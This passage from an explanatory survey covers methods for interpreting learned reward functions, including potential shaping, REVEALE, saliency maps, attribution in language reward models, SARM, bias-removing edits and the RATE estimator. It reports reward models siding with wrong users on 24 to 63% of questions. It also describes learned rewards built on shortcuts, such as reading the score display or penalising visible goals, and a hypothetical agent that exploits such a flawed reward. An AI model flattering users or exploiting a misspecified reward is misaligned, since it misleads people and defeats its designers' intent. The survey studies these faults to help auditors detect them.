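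Potential-based shaping can especially distort short explanations. Wehner and colleagues trained with a discount factor of 0.999, so passing through a state with a potential of 10 adds 9.99 to the total reward and then subtracts 10, which barely changes the average. If a stretch ends in that state, the 10 is never subtracted, and the average reward per step rises by 3.33 over three steps, but by only 0.13 over a full run of 75. MCTO's stretches average 2.76 steps, and because it selects for large reward differences, it could pick stretches that end where the potential is high.

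One fault reported in Wehner's thesis, a higher reward for standing on a person's cell, may be of this kind. It is harmless if the agent loses the extra reward when it steps off, but otherwise it gives the agent an incentive to stand there. A CTE that ends on the cell looks the same in both cases, so an auditor would need to see what happens to the reward when the agent leaves. In a related problem, Michaud and colleagues found that existing interpretability methods often respond to irrelevant changes in reward.

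Potential shaping also affects how to interpret the correlation scores, because a reader who overlooks the potentials scores lower even if they could predict the agent's behaviour perfectly.

### Eight million layouts and a thousand explanations

Coverage is the more obvious problem. The burning building has 36 cells, and if a person can be in any of them, the number of ways to place seven people is

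$$\binom{36}{7} = 8{,}347{,}680$$

Including the agent's position raises the count to about 300 million, without counting the obstacles, which also move from run to run. 1,000 of MCTO's CTEs contain about 5,500 steps in total and give 2,000 equations, or one for every 4,200 placements of the people. If the reward for each placement were unrelated to the others, a reader would know nothing about the rewards for more than 99.9% of them.

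No useful reward function is that irregular, and structure can greatly reduce the number of explanations needed. The true reward in this building depends on two numbers, the points for a rescue and the points for each step at the extinguisher. A reader who knew this form but not the numbers could work out both from one CTE. In the earlier illustration, the rescue stretch averaged 3.33 over three steps, which gives 10 points for a rescue. The other stretch averaged 0.67 over three steps, two of them at the extinguisher, which gives 1 point for each of those two.

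A less informed reader might assume only that the average reward is a weighted sum of the 46 features that Wehner and colleagues extracted from each stretch, plus a constant. That leaves 47 unknowns, which 47 independent equations would determine. Each CTE supplies two equations, so 24 CTEs could be enough. Slightly fewer would do, because some features overlap. For example, the steps spent in each quarter of the grid add up to the length of the stretch. The 800 training CTEs supply 1,600 equations. If the assumption were true, the networks should have been able to predict almost perfectly on every generator's CTEs, unless the training examples never varied a feature that mattered in the test.

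They did not, which suggests that the reward depends on something the 46 features omit, or that it isn't a weighted sum of them. This inference rests on the number of equations, and Wehner and colleagues did not test it.

The features themselves contain one source of non-linearity. Several are totals, such as the number of people rescued, while the network has to predict an average. Even the true reward function therefore requires a division:

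$$\bar r = \frac{10 \times \text{rescues} + \text{steps at the extinguisher}}{\text{length}}$$

A rescue adds 3.33 to the average of a three-step stretch but only 1 to the average of a ten-step stretch, so no fixed weight for rescues is right for both. A neural network can learn to divide by the length, but only from the lengths in its training data, and MCTO provides mostly short stretches. So some of the drop in scores between generators could come from the choice of features, even if the reward function were simple. Replacing the feature totals with averages would be an easy way to check this.

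Structure helps only if the reader assumes the right kind. In the example with five states, a reader who prefers the rewards that fit with the smallest sum of absolute values would conclude that $s_0$ is worth 6 and that $s_3$ and $s_4$ are worth nothing, but would still not know how to divide the remaining 6 points between $s_1$ and $s_2$. The CTE also contains no evidence that small rewards are more likely. Familiar assumptions are least reliable for faults like the dashboard light, where the function depends on something nobody expected.

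### Searching for the simplest equivalent reward

If potentials make a reward function harder to read, one remedy is to remove them before explaining anything. Jenner and Gleave (2022), in *Preprocessing Reward Functions for Interpretability*, look for the simplest function that is equal to the learned one up to potential shaping:

$$r' = \arg\min_{\hat r \sim r} J(\hat r)$$

Here $\hat r \sim r$ means the two functions differ only by potential shaping, and $J$ is a cost function meant to be low for readable functions. The method represents the potential as a small neural network, or as a table in a gridworld, and adjusts it step by step to lower $J$. It only queries the learned function, so it works with any kind of network. In the example with the middle state, the absolute values of the shaped rewards, 9 and −10, add up to 19. Adding a potential of −10 at the middle state makes both rewards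 zero.

Jenner and Gleave tried two kinds of cost function. One favours sparsity by keeping the average size of the rewards small, so that readers can focus on the few steps with a substantial reward. The other favours smoothness by making the reward change as little as possible from one step to the next. Since neither captures everything that makes a reward function readable, they suggest computing several versions and letting the user choose.

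The method worked well on rewards that the researchers had shaped themselves. In a 10 × 10 gridworld, the original reward was 1 at a goal in the top right corner and 0 elsewhere. They shaped it with potentials based on the distance to the goal, the negative of that distance, and random numbers. The search recovered a reward close to the original in all three cases, and it did similarly well on a reward for following a diagonal path.

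Simplification helped less with learned rewards. When Jenner and Gleave fitted functions to synthetic preference comparisons in the same gridworlds, the simplified versions still looked very noisy, although the goal was often somewhat easier to see. Functions from adversarial inverse reinforcement learning, the algorithm that Wehner and colleagues used, were even further from the true reward, and removing potentials couldn't make them match it. In mountain car, a standard task in which an underpowered car has to get up a hill, the simplified functions were still noisy but much easier to read than the originals, especially when the synthetic preferences had already favoured partial progress.

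Jenner and Gleave think the remaining noise in mountain car probably reflects real errors in the learned functions, because the same search produced clean results on shaped versions of the true reward. If so, the noise that Wehner and colleagues reported in their own reward function is probably not all harmless shaping either. A simpler presentation would help their readers with part of it, but they would still have to learn the real irregularities.

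Unlike a surrogate, the simplified function ranks all policies exactly as the original does, so it keeps the faults that matter. Two equivalent functions may still produce different agents if training stops short of the best policy, because shaping can make a task easier or harder to learn. The researchers judged readability by looking at plots and did not test whether readers of the simplified functions make better predictions.

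### Letting people reject explanations

Simplifying a learned reward function does not correct it if the training data supports the wrong function. In *Explanation-Guided Reward Alignment* (2023), Mahmud, Saisubramanian and Zilberstein use explanations to collect information missing from the data by asking a person. Their framework, REVEALE, starts with ranked pairs of trajectories. Many reward functions agree with these rankings, and REVEALE assigns each a probability.

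In one example, a self-driving car learns from data in which the driver always stops for a pedestrian walking two dogs. Four reward functions fit this data equally well. One rewards stopping for pedestrians and ignores dogs, one requires pedestrians and dogs together, one accepts either, and one rewards stopping for any object, even a plastic bag. People want the car to stop for either pedestrians or dogs. A car that learned to require both might not stop for a dog on its own, and the data contain no such case.

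REVEALE then alternates between two phases:

1. Verification. The program takes the most probable reward function and explains its output for states from the training data. Each explanation consists of the reward and an attribution over the state's features. A person accepts or rejects it. After a rejection, the program shows an explanation from another candidate function, and the person picks the better of the two or, if they can, supplies the correct attribution.
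2. Improvement. The program recalculates the probabilities, using both the trajectory rankings and the person's answers, and selects a new candidate.

The process ends when a reward function passes every test. In *Verification and Learning Using Explanations* (2023), a workshop version of the work, the judge is the person who gave the demonstrations and so knows what they were meant to show.

For the second function, the attribution for a pedestrian with dogs gives the dogs a low weight. This looks wrong even in a familiar scene, so the person never has to think of a dog without an owner. A gradient-based attribution describes how the reward would change if a feature changed slightly, so it carries information about situations outside the data, while a CTE contains only rewards the function gives to possible steps. This agrees with another theorem of Skalse and colleagues, that combining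 two data sources reduces ambiguity if each can resolve something the other leaves undetermined.

For a linear reward $R(s) = w^\top \phi(s)$, where $\phi(s)$ lists the features of the state, Mahmud and colleagues calculate how much each answer is worth. The gradient is the weight vector $w$ itself, so one correct attribution from the person reveals every weight. If the person only picks the better of two attributions, each choice removes half of the remaining candidates on average, and removing $x$ percent takes

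$$k = \log_2\frac{1}{1 - x/100}$$

choices. Seven would be enough for 99%. The formula assumes that the attributions point in random directions, which the researchers admit may not hold in practice. If the explanations show only the size of each weight and not its sign, up to $2^d$ functions remain for $d$ features, no matter how accurate the answers are.

They tested REVEALE in five small simulated domains where the training data contained a misleading pattern or lacked an important case. In Lava Land, for instance, the training data contained no lava. The table compares agents trained on rewards learned from trajectory rankings alone with agents trained on rewards learned from both rankings and choices between gradient attributions. It shows the average cost for the first four domains, where lower is better, and the average reward for Coin Rush.

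| Domain | Trajectory rankings only | With choices between explanations | True reward function |
|---|---|---|---|
| Water World | 6.33 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| Dog Walk | 4.19 | 2.01 | 2.00 |
| Lava Land | 7.72 | 2.50 | 2.50 |
| Navigation | 6.20 | 4.41 | 3.58 |
| Coin Rush (reward) | 0.00 | 29.11 | 29.34 |

Adding more trajectories could not replace explanations. Accuracy stopped improving at 128 trajectories for linear rewards and 1,024 for neural networks, because further data from the same source repeated the same patterns. Explanations reached their full effect after 64 choices in the linear domains and 256 in the other domains, which is far more than the formula suggests but still feasible for a person.

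The kind of explanation mattered a great deal. With attributions that omitted the sign, the cost in Dog Walk rose to 15.6, almost four times the cost without explanations. The person's answers showed that dogs were important but not whether the car should stop for them. This result contradicts Mahmud and colleagues' claim that any of their explanation types improves on trajectory rankings alone.

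The experiments appear to have simulated the person's answers from the true reward function, so the answers were always correct and unaffected by fatigue. Real people would sometimes accept a plausible but wrong attribution. In the version for linear rewards, every function that conflicts with an answer gets a probability of zero, so one mistake could permanently eliminate the function the person wants. The version for neural networks tolerates mistakes better, because its training loss balances the answers against the trajectory rankings.

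## Saliency maps and attribution for reward functions

With REVEALE, people judge a reward function from attributions, so the method only works if the attributions describe the function correctly. Michaud and colleagues examined how much an auditor can learn from attributions, using neural-network reward functions for simple games. They knew of no earlier work that applied interpretability methods for neural networks to reward functions. The closest was a 2019 paper in which Jacob Russell and Eugene Santos fitted decision trees to a reward function and compared the features that mattered in single states with those that mattered across all states.

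### Gradients and blurred patches

Gradient saliency, like the gradient attributions in REVEALE, uses the slope of the reward with respect to each input. For a step from state $s$ to state $s'$ by action $a$, it is

$$\frac{\partial R}{\partial (s,a,s')}$$

which has one entry for every number in the input. If the states are images, each pixel gets an entry, and drawing larger entries more brightly produces a saliency map.

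The gradient describes only the effect of small changes to the input. Suppose a driving reward depends on the brightness $l$ of the dashboard light, from 0 to 1, through $R = \sigma(10(l - 0.5))$, where $\sigma$ is the logistic function. Switching the light from fully on to off lowers the reward from 0.99 to 0.01, but the gradient when the light is fully on is only 0.07, which makes the light seem unimportant.

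Occlusion makes larger changes. It blurs one region of the image at a time and records how far the reward moves. Let $x$ be the image, and let the mask $m_i$ be 1 at the centre of region $i$ and fall to 0 around it. The blurred image and the score for the region are

$$x_i = (1 - m_i)\odot x + m_i \odot \mathrm{blur}(x), \qquad S_i = \lvert R(x) - R(x_i)\rvert$$

where $\odot$ multiplies pixel by pixel. Blurring hides exactly where an object is and, if the input contains several frames, how it is moving.

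Michaud and colleagues used gradients for small grids, where each pixel has its own meaning, and occlusion for Atari screens, where a ball or an enemy covers a block of pixels and no single pixel matters much. Shapley values and three other attribution methods worked poorly in their setting. They also made inputs by hand, often showing situations that would never occur in the game. These inputs take longer to make than a saliency map, but they can test a specific guess about the reward function.

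### A reward for not seeing the goal

Michaud and colleagues trained each reward function on steps from an expert's runs, with each step labelled with its true reward. Learning from these labels is much easier than learning from people's judgements, which are noisy and biased, so human error cannot explain the faults they found.

In CoinFlipGoal, a gridworld from Michaud and colleagues, the states are greyscale images of 11 × 11 pixels. A goal appears at random in the top left or bottom right corner, and the agent earns 1 for covering it and 0 otherwise. The true rule finds the goal in the state $s$ and checks whether the agent covers it in the next state $s'$. But the network's gradients were far larger for the pixels of $s'$ than for those of $s$, so it could hardly be following that rule. Michaud and colleagues guessed that it had learned a simpler one, which gives 0 if a goal is visible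 in $s'$ and 1 if not. The two rules always agree in this gridworld, because the goal disappears from view exactly when the agent covers it.

They tested the guess with three hand-made steps.

| Hand-made step | True reward | Learned reward |
|---|---|---|
| No goal anywhere | 0 | Close to 1 |
| Two goals, and the agent has just reached one | 1 | Close to 0 |
| Many goals | 1 | Strongly negative |

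The results confirmed that the network rewards the absence of a goal. The guess was still partly wrong, because the guessed rule only outputs 0 or 1 and the network also produced negative rewards. Michaud and colleagues concluded that the network penalises visible goals. The saliency map could not have shown this, because it indicates which pixels matter but not how they determine the reward.

The next test checked whether this fault would harm an agent. In a new environment called TwoGoals, both corners contain a goal from the start and the agent earns 1 for reaching either. The learned function's rewards were wrong almost everywhere, at about 0 for reaching a goal and slightly below 0 for everything else. Yet agents trained on it earned almost the same true return as agents trained on the true reward, probably because reaching a goal still earned a higher learned reward than anything else.

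The same fault could be disastrous in another environment. Michaud and colleagues describe one in which touching a certain object removes every goal. An agent trained on the learned reward function would go straight to that object and earn no true reward.

### The score display in Seaquest

For the Atari games Breakout and Seaquest, the networks received the four latest frames and predicted 1 whenever the player scored a point. In Breakout, where the player bounces a ball against a wall of bricks, occlusion mostly highlighted the ball, but in Seaquest it highlighted the score display. This is because Seaquest updates the displayed score when the reward arrives, so a network can predict the reward by detecting the changed digits, without having learned anything about the game. Breakout updates its display one step later, which is too late for the network to use the digits this way.

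Michaud and colleagues then removed the score from the screen without retraining the reward models. As the maps suggested, the Breakout model still gave the right rewards at the right times, while the Seaquest model's output became very noisy. They also trained agents with and without the score displayed and measured how much true reward the agents earned.

| Game and screen | Agent trained on true reward | Agent trained on learned reward | Second as a share of first |
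|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout, score shown | 360.3 | 141.9 | 39% |
| Breakout, score removed | 258.5 | 90.1 | 35% |
| Seaquest, score shown | 1746.0 | 712.0 | 41% |
| Seaquest, score removed | 934.0 | 540.0 | 58% |

With the score removed, agents trained on the learned reward did slightly worse relative to those trained on the true reward in Breakout, and better in Seaquest. The maps alone would have suggested that removing the score would hurt the Seaquest agent and not affect the Breakout agent. The exact relative returns mean little, because they have no error margins and removing the score also lowered the returns of agents trained on the true reward. But there is no sign of the collapse that the noisy output seemed to predict.

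The Breakout results also call for caution. Agents trained on that reward model earned less than 40% as much as agents trained on the true reward, even though the model depended on a sensible feature and its output looked right. This is possibly because agents in training reach situations that never occur in an expert's runs.

Michaud and colleagues conclude that attribution can suggest what a reward function depends on, and that hand-made inputs can then test the suggestion. They also conclude that attribution flags changes that may not matter for behaviour, because it gives every change in output equal weight. As in the burning building example, a large change in the rewards can leave behaviour as it was, while a small one can alter it. They add that engineers should not take finding no faults as proof of safety, since these methods can miss them.

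### Testing claims about Atari agents

Researchers often publish claims based on saliency maps without testing them. Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, searched 90 papers on reinforcement learning and found 46 claims about agents that relied on saliency maps. In all 46, researchers took the highlighted area to be what the agent was focusing on, and in 40 they also explained the agent's behaviour. Only three claims came with further experimental evidence. Some were impossible to test, such as the claim that an agent had noticed a diver but mistaken it for an enemy.

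Atrey and colleagues recommend stating claims based on saliency maps in a form that an experiment can refute: a concept is salient, which means the agent has learned a particular representation, which leads to a particular behaviour. They tested such claims in ToyBox, a set of Atari games in which researchers can set the position of every object. Moving an object inside the game produces a normal image, unlike blurring, which produces images the game could never draw. If the agent has learned the concept, the saliency should follow the object to its new position.

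They tested three claims on trained agents, using three kinds of saliency map:

- Breakout players often break through one side of the wall so that the ball bounces around behind it. The maps highlighted this tunnel, which supports a popular claim that agents learn to aim at tunnels. When Atrey and colleagues shifted the bricks sideways, the saliency on the tunnel grew weaker on the left and stronger on the right. It did not recover when they moved the ball and paddle to the left as well.
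- In Amidar, a game similar to Pac-Man, the displayed score was often as salient as the player's own figure. The researchers froze the score, made it count down, reset it at intervals or replaced it with random numbers. The agent earned less reward, by an amount that depended on the change, while the saliency on the score stayed almost the same. The correlation between the change in saliency and the change in reward was between 0.04 and 0.27, and only one of these results was statistically significant.
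- Enemies in Amidar seemed to become more salient as they approached. In 1,000 frames, the only significant correlation in the expected direction was −0.275, for one of five enemies. It fell to −0.028 when the researchers moved the enemies themselves.

The Amidar score is the most useful case for an auditor. The saliency map correctly showed that the agent depended on the score, since changing the score harmed its play. But the strength of the saliency didn't indicate how much each change would harm it. Atrey and colleagues therefore call saliency maps an exploratory tool rather than an explanatory one. An auditor can use them to decide what to test, but still has to run the tests.

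The tunnel experiment is a little less conclusive. It rules out the claim that the agent aims at tunnels in general, but the agent might still aim at tunnels only in the places where they usually appeared during training. All three experiments also concern policies, so they do not show how often saliency maps of reward functions are misleading. But Michaud and colleagues met the same standard with reward functions when they added goals to the grid and removed the score from the screen.

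### Splitting a language model's score

The final step of a reward model for language is simple enough to take apart exactly. Nadaf (2026), in *reward-lens*, presents a software library based on this step. By the last token of a response, the network has turned the text into a list of numbers $h$, which has 4,096 entries in the models that Nadaf tested. The reward head multiplies each entry by a fixed weight and adds up the results:

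$$r = w^\top h + b$$

The weights $w$ define a direction, and the score changes only if $h$ moves along it.

The list $h$ is itself a sum. It starts as a representation of the token, $h_{embed}$, and each layer adds two more terms. One comes from an attention block, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and the other from a multilayer perceptron (MLP), a small network that processes each token separately. The score therefore splits into one part per component:

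$$r = w^\top h_{embed} + \sum_{\ell}\left(w^\top \mathrm{attn}_\ell + w^\top \mathrm{mlp}_\ell\right) + b$$

Suppose $h$ has only two entries, $w = (2, -1)$ and $b = 0$. The representation starts at $(0.5, 0)$, the attention block adds $(1, 1)$ and the MLP adds $(0, -2)$. Then $h = (1.5, -1)$ and the score is 4, of which 1 comes from the starting representation, 1 from attention and 2 from the MLP. Real models also rescale $h$ just before the head, and this split leaves out that step.

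Nadaf applied the split to two openly available reward models with 32 layers each, Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B-v0.2 and ArmoRM-Llama3-8B-v0.1. For pairs of a preferred and a rejected response, he calculated each component's contribution to the difference in score. In both models, and in each of the three categories he lists, the last layer's MLP was among the ten largest contributors for at least 192 of 200 pairs. Taken at face value, this means that most of the preference arises at the very end of the network.

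Nadaf also looked for directions in $h$ that correspond to concepts, because an auditor cannot learn what is being rewarded from a list of layers. Nadaf found these directions by comparing the activations for contrasting texts. In the Skywork model, the directions for confidence and hedging both pointed towards higher reward, with cosine similarities to $w$ of 0.26 and 0.25. Since confidence and hedging are near opposites, both directions probably also contain something else, such as the length of the examples.

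### A reward made of labelled features

The sparse autoencoder, one of the three tools in the CHIVE study, offers a more systematic way to find such concepts. It is a small network that rewrites an activation $x$ using a few features from a very large set:

$$z = \mathrm{TopK}\big(W_{enc}(x - b_{pre})\big), \qquad \hat x = W_{dec}\,z + b_{pre}$$

The encoder calculates a strength for every feature, and TopK keeps the $K$ largest and sets the rest to zero. The decoder then uses the remaining strengths to produce $\hat x$, an approximation of $x$. Training minimises the error $\lVert x - \hat x\rVert^2$. Because only a few features are available for each text, each feature tends to come to represent a recognisable theme.

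In *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder*, Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2025) made the features part of the reward model. They call it SARM, for Sparse Autoencoder-enhanced Reward Model. They first trained a sparse autoencoder on activations from the middle layer of a Llama 3 language model, taking only the last token of each sentence so that the features would describe whole sentences. Then they discarded the later layers, froze the encoder and trained the rest on 80,000 preference pairs with the usual Bradley-Terry loss. The score is a weighted sum of features:

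$$r(x,y) = \sum_i z_i w_i$$

For the version based on the 8-billion-parameter Llama, this means 65,536 possible features, of which at most 192 are active for any response.

Zhang and colleagues labeled each feature by collecting texts that activated it and asking GPT-4o to describe what the texts had in common. These are four of the labels.

| GPT-4o's label | Weight in the reward |
|---|---|
| Calculations and programming | +0.000801 |
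| Ethical considerations | +0.000706 |
| Derogatory and offensive | −0.000828 |
| Harmful actions and advice | −0.000877 |

The signs of the weights are what most people would want, but the labels are less reliable than the weights. One text that the "ethical considerations" label is based on invites the user to ask further questions, so the feature may partly respond to polite closing lines. If so, the model is rewarding politeness that has been labeled as ethics. Labels of this kind did not measurably help readers in the CHIVE study.

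Zhang and colleagues also tested whether they could deliberately change the model's preferences. They multiplied the weight of the feature most closely associated with safe responses by a constant. On RewardBench 2, a benchmark for reward models, this raised the scores of good responses to safety prompts and barely changed the other scores. Part of this result is guaranteed, because multiplying $w_i$ by $c$ changes a response's score by exactly $(c - 1)\,w_i z_i$, which is zero if the response lacks the feature. But the test does show that the feature is active mainly on the intended responses.

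The largest SARM model scored 73.6 on RewardBench 2, compared with 72.3 for GPT-4.1 and 71.8 for Skywork-Llama-8B-v0.2, an ordinary reward model about twice the size. Replacing the trained encoder with a randomly initialised layer lowered the score to 68.4, so the trained features contribute to the result. The 73.6 was the highest score in the comparison, but the comparison left out the newer Skywork-Reward-V2 series. The result is encouraging, but it does not prove that a reward model can be made readable without lowering its score, and two smaller SARM models scored 62.5 and 64.2, below every ordinary reward model on the list.

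SARM's interpretability is built in, so its weighted sum is the reward itself, but the sum explains no other model. A developer who already has a reward model would have to replace it. Nadaf's library can split an existing model's score into sparse features, but he had not yet run that experiment. Even in SARM, the sum shows how features combine but not what in the text activated them, because the many layers below compute those activations.

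### Attribution against intervention

Nadaf compared attribution with activation patching. To patch a component, he ran the model on the preferred response, replaced the component's output with its output for the rejected response, and recorded how far the score fell. If attribution identified the components that matter, the two methods should rank them similarly.

He measured the agreement with Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 if two rankings are identical, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. Each figure covers the 64 attention blocks and MLPs of one model.

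| Category of the response pair | Skywork | ArmoRM |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | −0.445 | −0.282 |
| Correctness | −0.255 | +0.125 |
| Safety | −0.067 | +0.075 |
| Mean | −0.256 | −0.027 |

None of the six correlations shows useful agreement between attribution and patching, and the three with p-values below 0.05 are all negative. For the helpfulness pair in the Skywork model, attribution assigned the largest share, 5.60 points, to the last MLP, but patching the first MLP had the largest effect, 30.31 points. The late MLPs that ranked highest by attribution had patching effects near zero.

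Nadaf explains this by redundancy. He argues that other parts of the network can make up for a missing late component, but nothing can replace the early layers that everything else builds on. The point about early layers is sound, because the split counts only what a component adds directly to the final sum and misses an early layer's effect on the inputs of later ones.

Redundancy is a poor explanation for the last MLP, though, because no later component could compensate. Patching its output at the last token should lower the score by roughly the 5.60 points that attribution assigns to it, apart from the final rescaling. The near-zero effect may come from the library, which copies activations only up to the length of the shorter response. If the preferred response is longer, its last token, from which the model calculates the score, keeps its original activations. Changing the last MLP's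 output at earlier tokens then has no effect on the score.

The 30.31-point drop from swapping a single component also looks suspiciously large, since the average difference in score between preferred and rejected helpfulness responses was only 6.4 points. Mixing activations from two different texts may simply have disrupted the calculation, a risk that Nadaf acknowledges.

The experiment is also small, with one response pair per category. ArmoRM weighs 19 objectives differently for each prompt, but the attributions for it use a plain average of the 19 directions instead of the prompt's own weights. The results are therefore a good reason not to assume that attribution and causal importance agree, but they don't establish that the two are unrelated in reward models generally. Rerunning the comparison on many pairs of equal length would be an easy way to find out.

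### Biases that a linear edit can remove

If a reward model represents a bias as a single direction in $h$, developers can remove that direction and check whether the bias disappears. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tried this on five reward models, including the one that then led the RewardBench 2 leaderboard.

To find the direction for hedging, for example, they collected activations for answers that begin with an expression of doubt and for the same answers without it. The direction $p$ is the difference between the two averages, scaled to length 1. They then removed it from every activation:

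$$h_{null} = h - \alpha\,(p^\top h)\,p$$

With $\alpha = 1$, the edit removes the direction $p$ completely. The edit lowers the score by $\alpha\,(p^\top h)(w^\top p)$, which is the part of the score along $p$, scaled by $\alpha$. In the two-entry example with $h = (1.5, -1)$ and $w = (2, -1)$, removing $p = (1, 0)$ lowers the score from 4 to 1.

| Bias | Behaviour of the five reward models | Effect of a linear edit |
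|---|---|---|
| Length | An older model favoured long answers, while several newer ones penalised them | Much smaller in all five |
| Uncertainty | Accuracy fell by 22.6% on average when the correct answer sounded unsure | Smaller in all five |
| Position | Preferences shifted by 2 to 28% with an answer's place in a list | Smaller in three |
| Agreeing with the user | The models sided with a wrong user on 24 to 63% of questions they could otherwise answer | Also reduced agreement with users who were right |
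| Style of particular language models | Rewards correlated weakly with how typical a response was of a given model | Fein and colleagues expect a linear edit to fail |

Correcting a bias during training can produce the opposite bias, as the length result shows. Developers had chosen the newer models' training data to prevent a preference for long answers, and some of those models then chose short wrong answers over long correct ones.

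Agreement with the user is hard to edit out because the response that agrees is often also the correct one, so the direction for agreement overlaps with signals the model needs. Fein and colleagues argue that no single direction can capture the style of a particular language model, because the signal depends on the prompt and mixes with the content.

Whether a bias can be edited out may depend on the reward model. Fein and colleagues also tested whether a reward model prefers a statement of high confidence when it can identify the correct answer. Removing the confidence directions completely raised the correlation from 0.18 to 0.39 in one model but lowered it from 0.35 to 0.13 in another. Removing them at half strength left the second model's correlation at 0.35. The same edit can therefore remove a bias from one reward model and useful knowledge from another, so it has to be tested on each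 model.

Removing the length, position and uncertainty directions together lowered average accuracy on RewardBench 2 only slightly, from 70.1% to 69.3%. Fein and colleagues set a generous threshold for acceptable harm, five percentage points, and the loss was well below it.

Shinoda, Nishida and Nishida (2026), in *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention*, worked with single neurons instead of directions. They found neurons whose activity correlated with one of five stylistic features, such as length or the number of exclamation marks, and held them at their median values. Most of these neurons were in the early layers, so splitting the final sum would attribute little of the reward to them. The edit reduced how often one reward model chose the longer of two responses, from 54.9% to 51.7%. In the other model, the share barely changed, from 63.2% to 63.4%.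 Shinoda and colleagues suggest this is because the tuning procedure selected far fewer neurons in the second model. Another possibility is that a neuron's activity can correlate closely with length without causing the model to reward it.

### What the games and the language models share

In the gridworld, attribution identified the right image but not the rule. In the Skywork model, it pointed to the last layers, but the intervention, at least as Nadaf carried it out, contradicted this. The bias experiments succeeded where researchers changed something and measured the result, which also revealed edits that had no effect or did harm. Attribution alone would not have distinguished these cases. It is not enough even for SARM, whose arithmetic is exact, because someone still has to check that a feature means what its label suggests.

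Changes that don't matter for behaviour are also a problem in language models, where they are easy to miss. A language model chooses between responses to the same prompt. Suppose SARM's programming feature adds 2 points to every response to a programming question. An attribution of one response's score would list this feature near the top, even though it cannot affect which response wins. Comparing two responses to one prompt, as Nadaf does, cancels such contributions, but an auditor who reads the attributions of single scores has to subtract them separately.

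A real difference between responses may have little effect on what a language model writes. Fein and colleagues had each reward model pick the best of 64 answers to school mathematics questions. Removing the length direction cut the average strength of the correlation between reward and length from 0.076 to 0.007, but the accuracy of the chosen answers rose only from 62.1% to 62.8%. Shinoda and colleagues trained language models on preferences from their edited reward models. With the reward model that responded to the edit, one language model's answers became less than 2% shorter.

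## Counterfactual rewrites for language reward models

A counterfactual for the burning building has to consist of actions the agent can take. A counterfactual for text can be any response, because a reward model can score whatever somebody writes. The car that brakes with its dashboard light off therefore has an easy equivalent in language, the same answer without one suspicious feature. But it is hard to remove only that feature, because making an answer more polite or helpful changes many words at once, and any of them could affect the score. Researchers leave this editing to language models, which often change more than the instruction requires.

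### Changes that flip a preference

Jiang, Bewley and colleagues (2024), in *Interpreting Language Reward Models via Contrastive Explanations*, explain a reward model's preferences one comparison at a time. Each comparison is between two responses to the same prompt. They chose 15 attributes by hand, including correctness, clarity and informativeness, and had GPT-4o rewrite responses along each attribute by first picking out the relevant words and then changing them. A rewrite that flips the model's preference is a counterfactual, and one that doesn't is a semifactual.

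Suppose the preferred response scores 5 and the other scores 3. A less correct version of the preferred response scores 1 and loses the comparison, so it is a counterfactual. A less polite version scores 4 and still wins, so it is a semifactual. So this preference depended on correctness and would have held if the response were less polite. Wehner and colleagues' search for counterfactual trajectory explanations (CTEs) favours large reward differences, so it would tend to miss the semifactual.

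Jiang and colleagues describe the reward model as a whole by calculating how often rewriting a response along each attribute flips the preference. This rate also depends on how close the two responses' scores were before the rewrite. A rewrite that lowers the preferred response's score by 2 points flips the preference if that response led by 1 point, but not if it led by 3. So nearly every attribute will look important in a dataset of close pairs, and flip rates from different datasets are hard to compare.

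The method also cannot find a cause that is missing from the list of attributes, and a flip may be due to an unintended change in GPT-4o's rewrite.

### Rewriting twice

*RATE* (Reber, Richardson and colleagues, 2025) points out that subtracting a reward model's average score for negative responses from its average for positive ones measures only a correlation between sentiment and reward. This method, which the paper calls naive, needs no rewrites. If the negative responses also contain more typing errors, the difference includes the penalty for those errors, so a model that ignored sentiment completely would still appear to reward positive sentiment.

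They want to measure the average treatment effect instead, a quantity from causal inference:

$$\text{ATE} = \mathbb{E}\big[R(X, Y(1)) - R(X, Y(0))\big]$$

Here $X$ is a prompt, and $Y(1)$ and $Y(0)$ are otherwise identical responses with and without the attribute. A dataset contains only one of the two, so a language model has to write the other. Reber and colleagues used GPT-4o, which corrects typing errors even when told to change nothing else. Comparing an original with its rewrite therefore measures the combined effect of the attribute and the corrections.

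Their solution is to have GPT-4o rewrite the text a second time, back to the original value of the attribute, and to leave the original out of the comparison. Let $\mathrm{Re}(y, w)$ be a rewrite of $y$ that has the attribute if $w = 1$ and lacks it if $w = 0$. For a response that has the attribute, the difference is

$$\delta = R\big(x, \mathrm{Re}(\mathrm{Re}(y,0),1)\big) - R\big(x, \mathrm{Re}(y,0)\big)$$

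and for a response that lacks it,

$$\delta = R\big(x, \mathrm{Re}(y,1)\big) - R\big(x, \mathrm{Re}(\mathrm{Re}(y,1),0)\big)$$

RATE (Rewrite-based Attribute Treatment Estimator) is the average of $\delta$ over all responses. GPT-4o corrects the typos in both texts of every comparison, so the corrections cancel out.

Reber and colleagues tested this on film reviews. The attribute they used was whether a review starts with a vowel, which should not affect the reward. They then added typing errors only to the reviews that start with a vowel. The table shows two of their examples, the first with errors in 30% of its words. The last two columns give the estimated effect of starting with a vowel.

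| Review | Original | Rewrite | Rewrite of rewrite | Effect from original and rewrite | Effect from the two rewrites |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starts with a vowel, has typing errors | −7.6 | −5.6 | −5.6 | −2.0 | 0 |
| Starts with a consonant, has none | −5.2 | −5.2 | −5.1 | 0 | −0.1 |

From these two reviews, the naive method estimates an effect of −2.4, the difference between the two originals. Comparing originals with rewrites gives an average of −1.0, and RATE gives −0.05. Rewriting the second review introduced another accidental change. To make it start with a vowel, GPT-4o replaced "My girlfriend" with "An ex-girlfriend", and the second rewrite changed this to "My ex-girlfriend". The couple has broken up in both texts that RATE compares, so the breakup doesn't affect the estimate.

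In the full experiment, the naive and single-rewrite estimates moved further from zero as the researchers added more typing errors, while the RATE estimate stayed close to zero. They also used a sentiment classifier in place of a reward model, since its output should not depend on length. When they made positive reviews longer on average than negative ones, the naive estimate of the effect of length was large, while the RATE estimate was near zero. The single-rewrite estimate was also near zero, but drifted downwards as the correlation between length and sentiment grew.

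Reber and colleagues prove that RATE gives the right answer on average under two assumptions. First, the accidental changes must not depend on the direction of the rewrite. Second, their effect must simply add to the rest of the reward:

$$R = R_{W,Z}(x, w, z) + R_\xi(x, \xi)$$

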